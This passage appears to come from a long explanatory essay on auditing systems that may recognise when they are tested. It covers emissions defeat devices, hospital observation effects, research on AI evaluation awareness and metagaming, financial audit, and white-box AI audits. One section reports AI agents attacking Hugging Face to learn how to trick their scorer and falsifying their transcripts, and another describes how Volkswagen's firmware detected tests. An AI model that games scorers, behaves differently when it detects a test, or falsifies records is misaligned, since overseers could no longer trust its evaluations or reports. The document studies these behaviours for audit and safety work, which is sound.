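- The town section averages more than 33 km, while the average city trip in Germany is 10 km, so a car could pollute heavily at first and compensate later.

They report that the ICCT showed the European Commission evidence of this last pattern in 2018. The rules also exclude some temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. The on-road limit for NOx was at first 168 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 80 in the laboratory, so manufacturers could design cars to emit an amount between the two on the road.

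*Reassessment of Excess NOx from European Diesel Cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) examines 1,400 government tests conducted under controlled conditions on cars approved before the on-road test existed. Emissions exceeded a threshold classed as suspicious in 85 per cent of tests on Euro 5 cars and 77 per cent of tests on early Euro 6 cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation chose the threshold itself, so exceeding it doesn't prove that a car had a defeat device. But rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2020 and 2022 made many known emission-control strategies much harder to defend. The court accepted only immediate dangers as a justification, and it rejected software that reduces emission controls below 15 °C or above 33 °C, because such temperatures are common in Europe.

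Meyer and colleagues say the on-road test helped lower real emissions but leaves out some driving conditions. In 2025 the ICCT estimated that 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe. It also reported that even some cars approved under the strictest standards emitted two to four times the limit.

### People who know they are being watched

Hospitals often measure hand hygiene by sending an auditor to watch the staff. In 2014 Srigley and colleagues published a way to measure how much the watching changes the result. In two units of a teaching hospital, an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers for eight months and also tracked where the hospital's auditors were. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour on average, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. The rate was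 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so the auditors probably hadn't just come at busy times. The researchers found no significant change inside patients' rooms. The system didn't record missed occasions, so it can't give a true rate of compliance, but its counts can be compared because it worked the same way whether or not an auditor was present.

Rethans and colleagues made a similar comparison with 36 Dutch general practitioners in 1991. They used standardized patients, people trained to present the same complaint in the same way. The doctors saw them in an examination and in their own surgeries, where the standardized patients arrived unannounced among the real ones. The doctors did better in the examination, and a doctor's examination score was a poor guide to his or her work in the surgery. As with the cars, we can't tell the cause from the gap alone. Some of it may come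 from the setting, since a doctor with a full waiting room has less time than a candidate in an examination.

### Measuring recognition in AI models

Researchers check whether an AI model recognizes that it is being tested by asking it directly, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activity. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it came from a test suite or a live service. A transcript's score is the share of the model's answers that identify it as an evaluation. The model's AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one,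 counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

The scores depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated some other models' AUROC by up to 0.08. The choice of real conversations also affects the scores, because every model tended to rate conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The model that produced the conversation accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores. A ranking of models can therefore change with the mix of conversations.

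Asking the model about tests may also make it more likely to answer that it is being tested. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all rise equally, but it is biased if the scores of ambiguous real conversations rise more than the rest. The method assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. They regard the result as an upper limit on how well a model would recognize tests without being asked.

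Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of alignment-test samples containing such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one training run. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI said the run was part of the training of its model o3. The run came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to improve the model's abilities. None of the training tasks were alignment tests.

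The same remarks stayed at zero in tests of ability. A broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming, which means reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that the task doesn't mention, became more common in both kinds of test. Incentives also affected how often the model remarked on evaluation. In one test the model learned that a score above a threshold would prevent its release, and its remarks about evaluation became much more frequent over the training run. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a score below the threshold would prevent release, there was no such increase.

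During the run, the rate of misaligned actions in many alignment tests stayed high or rose even as metagaming increased. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's results are always too favourable when it notices a test.

Other developers have reported higher rates. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document published with the model, in which remarks about being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent over training. The two companies' percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which model recognizes tests more often. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not be reliable.

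### Recognition that the model does not mention

If a model rarely mentions being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned evaluation less than 1 per cent of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware of it. Even a model that does write out its reasoning may omit some of what influences its answer.

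In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, the model has a reason to falsify a log that shows values over a required limit. Between the end of the training run and the released model, metagaming (reasoning about the test) fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The later training may have taught the model to act honestly for its own sake, or to leave its reasoning about the test unwritten. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to distinguish the two, and warns that training a model directly against such reasoning could make the reasoning harder to detect.

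Heidari and colleagues searched the activations of six models with public weights for signs that the models recognised a test without saying so. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations. At the best layer of each model, this average difference separated real conversations from the questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of the replies to the honesty questions showed no sign of test awareness, according to another model that graded them.

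The two measures were only weakly correlated across prompts, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. But when the researchers shifted the activations towards the "evaluator" side while the model was writing, three of the models mentioned tests more. The internal difference can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it poorly predicts whether a particular reply will mention a test. Real conversations and test questions also differ in subject and style, so some of the separation may come from those differences rather than from recognizing a test.

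### Making tests resemble ordinary use

The most realistic test material comes from users' past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replays them to a new model. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with their forecast from the replayed conversations.

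They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. By their measures, the new models took the replays for tests about as often as they did real traffic, and far less often than they did traditional evaluations. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty.

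The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. The worst error was for a type of misbehaviour called calculator hacking, for which the replays gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real service, especially when the model uses outside tools whose state has changed since the original conversation.

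A replay also contains earlier replies from another model, which may reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by regenerating the last part of each conversation with the model under study. Even after they replaced nine messages, how test-like the conversation looked still depended on which model had produced the original. Williams and colleagues reduce the problem by replaying conversations from models in the same series as the one under study. Outsiders can also use the method with public collections of conversations, but the resulting forecasts are weaker.

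### Covert tests, random timing and ordinary use

To check whether the software recognizes tests, the lender's auditor can submit the same application twice, once openly as part of the audit and once through the website as an apparently ordinary customer. If the software has no random element and ignores earlier applications, different decisions show that it treats the audit differently. Matching decisions are less informative, because the software may have recognized both applications as tests.

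Covert applications take more work than open ones because each needs a believable identity, a separate internet address and a plausible time of submission. An auditor may not be able to produce 3,000 of them convincingly. They also involve deception, and a false statement on a loan application may be illegal even when an auditor makes it. Medical researchers can reduce the ethical problem by asking doctors to consent in advance to unannounced visits from standardized patients, though each visit still takes time from a real patient. A lender could similarly agree to receive covert applications at any time during the year. This would make the deception fairer, but it would also give the lender a reason to look for the fakes. For this reason, American regulators keep their exact methods for testing cars on the road secret, but the secrecy also makes those methods harder for outsiders to check.

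Random timing is cheaper and deceives nobody, because the auditor tests openly on days the lender can't predict. The lender therefore can't install clean software just for the week of the audit. If a biased version runs on 30 per cent of days, the chance that ten randomly chosen days all miss it is less than 3 per cent. The lender has to keep the system open to inspection all year, which disrupts its work a little. Random timing doesn't help if the system can detect the test. Volkswagen's software detected the EPA's test cycle even though the agency chose some of the cars at random.

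Observing the system in ordinary use avoids the problem because there is no test to recognize. Roadside instruments can measure the exhaust of passing cars without the drivers doing anything, and Meyer and colleagues cite an analysis of 700,000 such measurements in European cities. But the auditor can't control the inputs, so a difference between northern and southern applicants may again come from their occupations and not their addresses. Privacy can also restrict the sample. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data for improving its models, and left out business customers, so its rates may not hold for the people it excluded. By the time ordinary use reveals a fault, real applicants have already been denied loans because of it.

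A practical plan is for the auditor to run most of the paired applications openly, repeat a random few hundred covertly, and compare the results with real decisions that applicants have agreed to share. If the lender doesn't allow covert applications and the shared decisions don't show whether it treats tests differently, the auditor should limit the conclusion to applications that the lender could have recognized as tests.

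## Testing the records and controls around the process

If the lender's software can recognize a test application, the lender's records may be more useful than further tests. People usually leave documents when they write the software, approve changes to it and buy the data it uses. Financial auditors routinely work with such documents. They can't check every payment a large company makes, so they check a sample and also test the procedures meant to keep all the payments correct.

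The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, since renumbered AS 2301, divides this work into tests of controls and substantive procedures. Tests of controls check whether safeguards, such as a second signature, worked. Substantive procedures check the recorded amounts directly. Auditors often begin with a walkthrough. SuperfastCPA's *AUD CPA Practice Questions*, an exam guide for American accountants, describes this as tracing a transaction from its start to the financial statements.

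### One purchase invoice

Suppose the lender opens its books and the auditor picks an invoice for 24,000. It covers a one-year licence to a database from 1 July, and the lender's financial year ends on 31 December.

In the walkthrough, the auditor follows the purchase from beginning to end. An analyst asked for the database, her manager approved the request, and the purchasing department sent the supplier an order. When the invoice arrived, a clerk compared it with the order and with the analyst's note that she had received the data. Payments above 10,000 need a second signature, so the finance director signed too. The clerk then paid the supplier and entered the cost in the ledger, from which the lender compiles its accounts. At each step the auditor asks the person responsible to show what they did and explain what they would have done if the documents hadn't matched. The auditor learns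 how the procedure is meant to work and where an error could get through, but can't tell from one invoice whether the staff followed the procedure all year.

The auditor next tests one control, the second signature. On this invoice, the auditor checks that the finance director had the authority to sign and did so before the money went out. The auditor repeats the check on a random sample of the year's other payments above 10,000. If the sample has 29 payments and all of them pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the control failed on fewer than about 1 in 10 of those payments. But a signature doesn't show that the director read the invoice. Invoices that she queried or refused would be better evidence that she reads them.

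For the substantive test, the auditor compares the ledger entry with the invoice, the licence contract and the bank statement. All four show 24,000. But only six months of the licence fall in this financial year, so this year's cost should be 12,000, with the rest carried into the next. If the clerk entered the full 24,000 as this year's cost, the accounts are wrong even though the second signature was in order. The control can also fail when the entry is right, as when a clerk correctly records an invoice that nobody approved.

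Where the auditor starts also affects which errors a test can find. Picking ledger entries and looking for their invoices can expose invented purchases, but it can't find unrecorded purchases, because they have no entry to pick. To find those, the auditor has to start from suppliers' invoices or the bank statement and look for the matching ledger entries.

### The audit risk model

The auditor can do less direct checking if the controls are good. A formula from audit textbooks, which AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* also gives, expresses the trade-off:

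audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the current American standard, defines the terms. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

- Audit risk is the risk that the accounts are materially misstated and the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on them.
- Inherent risk is how prone an item in the accounts is to a material misstatement, before considering any controls.
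- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent such a misstatement or detect it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a misstatement that exists.

If the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent and estimates inherent risk at 80 per cent and control risk at 50 per cent, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent. In 100 such audits, 80 sets of accounts would be misstated without any controls. The controls prevent or correct half of those, and the auditor misses one in eight of the remaining 40, which leaves 5 misstated sets undetected.

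The chance that accounts with a clean opinion are misstated is higher than the 5 per cent. In the same 100 audits, 60 sets of accounts are right. If the auditor raises no false alarms, 65 companies receive a clean opinion, and 5 of them, or about 8 per cent, have misstated accounts.

The detection risk determines how many invoices the auditor has to check. Suppose a material misstatement in purchases means at least 1 invoice in 20 is wrong. The table gives the smallest random sample that keeps audit risk at 5 per cent.

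| Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 6.25% | 55 |
| 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 80% | 20% | 31.25% | 23 |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 28 |

The PCAOB therefore allows auditors to do less other work when they have enough evidence that control risk is low. Doing less is dangerous if that evidence is misleading. An auditor who puts control risk at 20 per cent when the controls don't work at all will check 23 invoices and face an audit risk of about 25 per cent.

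The percentages are judgements, because nobody has observed enough identical lenders to measure how often their purchase records go wrong. Two competent auditors could reasonably choose 60 and 80 per cent for the same company. The PCAOB says only that audit risk is "a function of" its components and does not prescribe multiplying them. Many auditors rate the risks as high, medium or low.

Multiplying single estimates also treats the risks as unrelated, but the same cause can raise all three. Managers who need to hide a loss have a reason to misstate the accounts, the power to overrule the controls, and the means to forge documents for the auditor. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against error, and requires auditors to consider whether managers could override them.

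The effect can be large. Suppose that managers at 10 of 100 companies falsify the accounts and defeat every control, and that they deceive the auditor at 8 of those 10. At the other 90, inherent risk is 78 per cent, control risk 44 per cent and detection risk 5 per cent. The averages over all 100 companies are still 80, 50 and 12.5 per cent, so the formula still gives 5 missed misstatements. The real number is between 9 and 10, and 8 of them are frauds.

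### Around or through the computer

When companies moved their bookkeeping to computers in the 1950s and 1960s, auditors disagreed about how to treat the machine. Some audited "around" it, as if it were one of Ashby's black boxes. They took a sample of invoices, worked out by hand what the computer should have produced, and compared this with the printout. They didn't need to understand the program, but they needed paper records of its inputs and detailed printouts of its outputs.

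Others wanted to go "through" the computer and test the program. One method was the test deck, a stack of punched cards with invented transactions, some deliberately wrong. If the program was supposed to reject invoices without an order number, the auditor included one and checked whether the program paid it. Auditors could also read the code, or write their own version of the program and run the company's real data through both.

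Auditing around the computer can miss a rule that applies only to rare transactions. A test deck can include such transactions, but the company may supply a copy of the program without the rule for the test.

The dispute intensified in 1973, when Equity Funding, an American financial company, collapsed. Its staff had entered tens of thousands of fictitious life insurance policies into its computer and sold many of them to other insurers. When auditors asked for the files behind a sample of policies, employees forged them. Many commentators concluded that auditors had to learn about computers. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) concluded instead that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. The committee's view was reasonable. The program processed the false policies correctly, so even a perfect understanding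 of it would not have shown that they were false, but writing to the supposed policyholders would have revealed that many did not exist.

Auditors now often need both methods, because many systems approve and record transactions without paper. Submitting paired applications to the lender is a way of auditing around the computer. Checking who can change the decision software, and whether the software rejects an unapproved change, is part of auditing through it.

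### Process validation in drug manufacture

Similarly, the FDA tells drug makers in its guidance *Process Validation* (2011) that inspecting and testing a product is not enough to assure its quality, which has to be designed or built in. The FDA asks for particular care over the process when sampling or detection limits make a property hard to measure, as with microbial contamination.

The FDA defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from design through to commercial production, to establish that a process can consistently deliver a good product. It describes three stages:

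1. The manufacturer designs the process and finds out which variations affect the product, for example through experiments that change several inputs together.
2. The manufacturer checks the building and equipment, then makes commercial batches and samples them more heavily than usual. It must complete this stage before selling the drug.
3. The manufacturer keeps collecting data during routine production, because materials, equipment and staff change.

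In the second stage, the usual staff should make the batches under normal conditions. Otherwise the data might reflect a special effort for the validation, much as a doctor's exam score may be a poor guide to their everyday practice.

The guidance is not binding, but process validation is a legal requirement. American law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacturing methods don't conform to good practice, even if the batch passes every test on the finished product.

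Before 2011, many manufacturers thought validation meant making three good batches. Three successes alone are very weak evidence, since with 95 per cent confidence they rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. The 2011 guidance recommends enough samples to give statistical confidence, without setting a fixed number of batches. According to the guidance, qualifying a process without understanding its variations may not assure quality.

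Validation works well for drugs partly because physics and chemistry connect the process to the product. If a sterilizer keeps every article hot enough for long enough, the microbes die. A signed form approving a change to the lender's software has no such dependable connection to the lender's decisions.

### Power's criticism of audits

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that audits tend to become checks of paperwork about controls. By then, audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could seldom judge the surgery or teaching themselves, so they examined the organization's systems for checking its own work, which Power called the "control of control".

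Power thought auditing an organization through its documents could go wrong in two ways. The organization may learn which documents the auditors want and produce them while the real work continues as before. Or having to document the work may change it, as when teachers favour activities that are easy to record. He also argued that the benefits of auditing are hard to measure, so a scandal usually leads to demands for more or better audits, and few people ask whether auditing works.

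At the lender, a compliance officer might sign a form for every software change, stating that the change does not use the applicant's neighbourhood. An auditor could find a signed form for all 40 of the year's changes and report that the control worked, even if the officer had only asked the programmers and nobody had checked the software.

Auditors can reply that they need records to find out what happened because they arrive after the event, and that their standards require more than checking paperwork. For significant risks, PCAOB rules call for substantive procedures aimed at each risk, however good the controls look. In an audit of controls, the PCAOB tells auditors to start from the accounts, work out what could go wrong, and test the controls that address it. They don't have to test a control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement.

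This is a good reply for financial audit, where an auditor can count the stock or ask a bank for the balance. It is less convincing for a hospital's quality of care or an AI developer's safety procedures, because there may be no equivalent of the bank balance. The standards also describe what auditors should do, while Power was describing what they tend to do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* gives his view some support. It reports recent shortcomings in auditors' work on fraud and warns them against concentrating on errors and overlooking fraud, though it doesn't measure how often audits miss fraud.

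### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's leading share index, in 2018. Its balance sheet included 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of its total assets, that a trustee supposedly held for it in two Philippine banks. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents recording the deposits were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 statements. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency on 25 June.

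The trustee arrangement had earlier involved a bank in Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask that bank directly about accounts said to contain up to a billion euros, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. An auditor could have found that these records matched the ledger perfectly, because the people who supplied both wanted them to match. Comparing records in this way catches careless mistakes but can't expose a consistent set of forgeries.

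If the auditor had asked the Singapore bank directly, it would probably have discovered years earlier that the money was missing. The auditor has to find the bank's address independently and receive the reply without it passing through the company or trustee. The auditor also needs to know that the person replying has the authority to speak for the bank, because one of the Philippine banks said that an employee had apparently produced a false certificate.

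For financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, American PCAOB rules explicitly require auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or to obtain equally relevant and reliable evidence by directly accessing an outside source's information. Journal of Accountancy's *New PCAOB standard addresses confirmation in audit* notes that auditors must keep control of the confirmation process. They also can't rely only on negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, because silence may mean that nobody read the letter. In *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*, Bramwell reports a similar requirement from the AICPA's standards board. These rules did not apply to Wirecard's German audits, and a confirmed balance would not show that the business behind the money was real.

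### What agents' records showed about motive

Investigators of AI agents can sometimes read the messages the agents exchanged and the reasoning they wrote before acting. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used both to study the motive behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

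OpenAI had given the agents a set of security exercises that an automated scorer would mark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. An observer who saw only the attack might reasonably guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

The messages and reasoning support this. Many agents had correctly concluded that their exercises were impossible to solve as set, and had found a way to produce the final answer the scorer required. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly, so they thought a stolen answer would not help. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The motive therefore depended on a mistaken belief, and an investigator who saw only the attack and the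 real scorer would have had no reason to suspect it.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To see whether transcripts were missing, they took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is the same kind of check as starting from suppliers' invoices and looking for the ledger entries.

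Completeness mattered because OpenAI had first supplied only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators initially thought a name in the messages referred to a phase of a project. They did not learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit, when OpenAI gave them the larger set.

The agents also had a reason to falsify their records. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the set showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people. More skilful falsification could have escaped notice. This is less of a concern for the finding about motive, because the agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their written reasoning, though such reasoning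 can be incomplete even when unaltered.

A further weakness is that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading, and about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. It made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. By comparison, under PCAOB rules, financial auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help.

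The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. They and OpenAI also agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week, but not of whether later models will have the same tendency.

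### Evidence from outside the lender

The lender's auditor can apply the same precautions to the 40 signed forms. The auditor could find a change that nobody approved by starting from the software versions that have run on the lender's servers and looking for the form behind each. Starting from the forms would show only whether each one is complete. If an outside company runs the servers, the auditor can ask that company directly for the dates of software changes.

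The invoice for 24,000 may also be useful if the database it covers contains statistics about neighbourhoods. A financial auditor has no further interest in the invoice once the lender has divided the cost between the two years, but an auditor of the lender's claim would want to know why a lender that says it ignores neighbourhoods pays for such data. The reason may be innocent, such as planning where to advertise. The auditor can ask the supplier for its log of the lender's requests. If the log shows one request for each loan application, a second or so before the decision, advertising is an unlikely explanation. The auditor would then have a specific reason to examine the code, because the software could be using the neighbourhood data in the decision or looking it up and discarding it.

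## Examining the internals and asking for explanations

Suppose the supplier's log shows a request just before each decision, and the lender lets the auditor read the program. If the program puts the neighbourhood data in a variable that no later step uses, the neighbourhood does not affect the decision. That would settle the lender's claim for this version of the software, even for applications that no test would have covered.

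The auditor can probably trace the variable in an afternoon if programmers wrote the rules by hand, but if the software is a neural network with millions of weights, the auditor can see every weight and still not know what any of them does.

### What access to the internals adds

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous AI audit. Queries can miss faults that only unusual inputs trigger, and auditors can't use them to test each part of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes only from the filter, the model may comply when someone bypasses the filter.

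With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes as each number in the input rises. If the gradient of the lender's score with respect to the neighbourhood index is −0.02 for some application, raising the index by one point would lower that score by about 0.02, so the neighbourhood affects the score. A gradient of zero would show only that small changes to the index make no difference for that application.

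Gradients also speed up the search for failures, because the auditor can use them to repeatedly adjust the input toward a failure. This is harder with text, which can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, but researchers have found ways to do it. Searches of this kind on a model with public weights produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. So an auditor without a system's weights can sometimes search on another model whose weights are public, though the attack may not transfer.

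An auditor can also change the activations directly. Casper and colleagues expect this to expose some faults that are hard to find through inputs, such as hidden triggers. But real inputs may never produce the altered activations, so the auditor needs to follow up any failure found this way. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. If a few examples bring back a harmful ability that the developer had tried to remove, the ability was only dormant.

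Documents and training data help the auditor decide where to look. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, the auditor can test for that group's biases. Researchers searched popular training sets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The auditor can also check whether the test questions were in the training data.

### Preventing leaks

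Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals might then misuse. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to address these risks.

The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run analyses there through an interface. It can also give them a mock model to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one. Neither approach fully protects the weights, because some analyses return enough information to reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and they call the design of such interfaces an open research problem.

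Auditors can also work at the developer's offices, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work at nuclear sites. The legal arrangements can follow those of financial auditing, which include confidentiality clauses, agreed terms for each audit and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. They concede that without outside legal backing, a company may have less control over visiting auditors than over its own staff.

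### The case for starting with queries

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor can never establish how a system behaves without access to the finished system. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on how the developer trains them.

Knowing the training procedure isn't enough to verify how a system works either, though it can help an auditor decide what to ask. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who saw the weighting in 2017 could have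 asked Facebook to justify it, but would have needed access to the running system to measure its effect.

Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to its weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part. Queries reveal few trade secrets, and they let auditors try situations that have not yet arisen and use the same test on many systems. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal whether the developers followed good practice or what they intended, which often matters in law.

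The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues define white-box access to include queries, and Cen and Alur say that queries are not always sufficient. The papers differ over how often an auditor should go beyond queries. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because an audit designed for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each.

A regulator with 200 lenders to check could send all of them the same paired applications and inspect the software only where the results look suspicious. But a lender that recognizes the applications could treat them fairly and pass, and nobody would inspect its software. The regulator can reduce this risk by also inspecting the software of a few lenders chosen at random.

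### Test detection in engine firmware

Official emissions tests were standard and worked on any car, both merits that Cen and Alur value. They were also public, so Volkswagen could program its cars to detect them. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the cars did this. The researchers analysed firmware, the program stored in the engine controller, which they obtained from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. The enthusiasts also traded technical documents that carried the copyright of Bosch, the controller's manufacturer. The researchers couldn't be certain that these documents were genuine, but they checked key parts against the code.

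The program keeps a yes-or-no value, and "yes" means that the car may be under test. It is set in these steps:

1. When the engine starts, the program sets the value to "yes" if the air pressure and three temperatures are within wide limits. The coolant, for example, can be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C, so nearly every drive begins in test mode.
2. The program then tracks time and distance. It stores several pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance that a car on a particular official test could have covered by each moment.
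3. When the car goes outside a pair of curves, the program rules out that test for the rest of the drive. If a pair allows 2 to 3 km after five minutes and the car has covered 4 km, it can't be on that test.
4. Once the program has ruled out every stored test, it sets the value to "no", and the engine switches to its road settings.

If the program misclassifies an ordinary drive as a test, the car just runs cleanly for longer. The serious error for the manufacturer would be treating a test as an ordinary drive. General Motors had used a cruder version in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests were run with the air conditioning off, so the car changed its fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine.

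In its documents, Bosch called Volkswagen's yes-or-no value the "acoustic condition". An auditor who read only a list of the program's functions might have mistaken it for a noise setting.

Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a tool that searches firmware for pairs of curves used in this way. They ran it on 963 firmware images (copies of the program) and finished analyzing 924, though their introduction gives 926. The tool found a potential defeat device in 406 images, 333 of which had at least one active pair of curves. In the other 73, the curves had values that no drive could match. The researchers confirmed that the value changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation in 247 images. Analyzing an image took less than two minutes on average, while a single laboratory drive takes about half an hour.

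Road tests can show that a car emits too much, and many careful ones can narrow down the reason, but they can't show how the software developed. The documents describe no curves in 2006, five pairs in 2007 and seven in 2009, and some later firmware had ten. Some of the newer curves were so loose that they would have matched many ordinary drives, and one pair matched ten official tests. Four firmware images for the Volkswagen Passat, from December 2014, also checked the steering wheel and ruled those tests out if it was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second.

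Road tests also can't show who wrote the software. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created both Volkswagen's device and another in the Fiat 500X, and that the carmakers then enabled them. They found no evidence that the carmakers wrote any of the code.

Firmware analysis also has limits. It doesn't measure pollution, and CurveDiff finds only defeat devices that use curves. The researchers had to find the Fiat's device by hand because it uses a timer. The 518 images in which CurveDiff found nothing could therefore contain other devices. Code that weakens the emission controls may also have a legal justification, but in *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger report that the suspicious logic Domke found in dozens of engine programs usually turned out to be what a court recognized as a defeat device.

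### Reading a neural network with a linear probe

A neural network has no variable called "neighbourhood", or even a misleadingly named one. A linear probe is a simple way to check whether its activations contain a particular piece of information. To look for the neighbourhood in the lender's network, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as 100 applications from the north and 100 from the south.
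2. Run each application through the network and record the activations at one layer, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ.
3. Find weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *b* for which the score *s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b* is positive for as many northern applications as possible and negative for southern ones. Together, the weights define a direction among the activations.
4. Score applications that were not used in the fitting and count how many the probe classifies correctly.

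The probe may succeed by tracking the wrong feature. Suppose the activation *h*₁ is 5 for dock workers and 1 for office workers, and none of the activations depends on the address. If 90 of the 100 northern applicants and 10 of the 100 southern ones work at the docks, and the rest work in offices, the fitting might give *s* = *h*₁ − 3. Dock workers then score 2 and office workers −2, so the probe classifies 90 per cent of the applications correctly by tracking occupation instead of address.

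The auditor can expose the mistake by testing the probe on new applications in which half the applicants from each district work at the docks. The probe's accuracy would then fall to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

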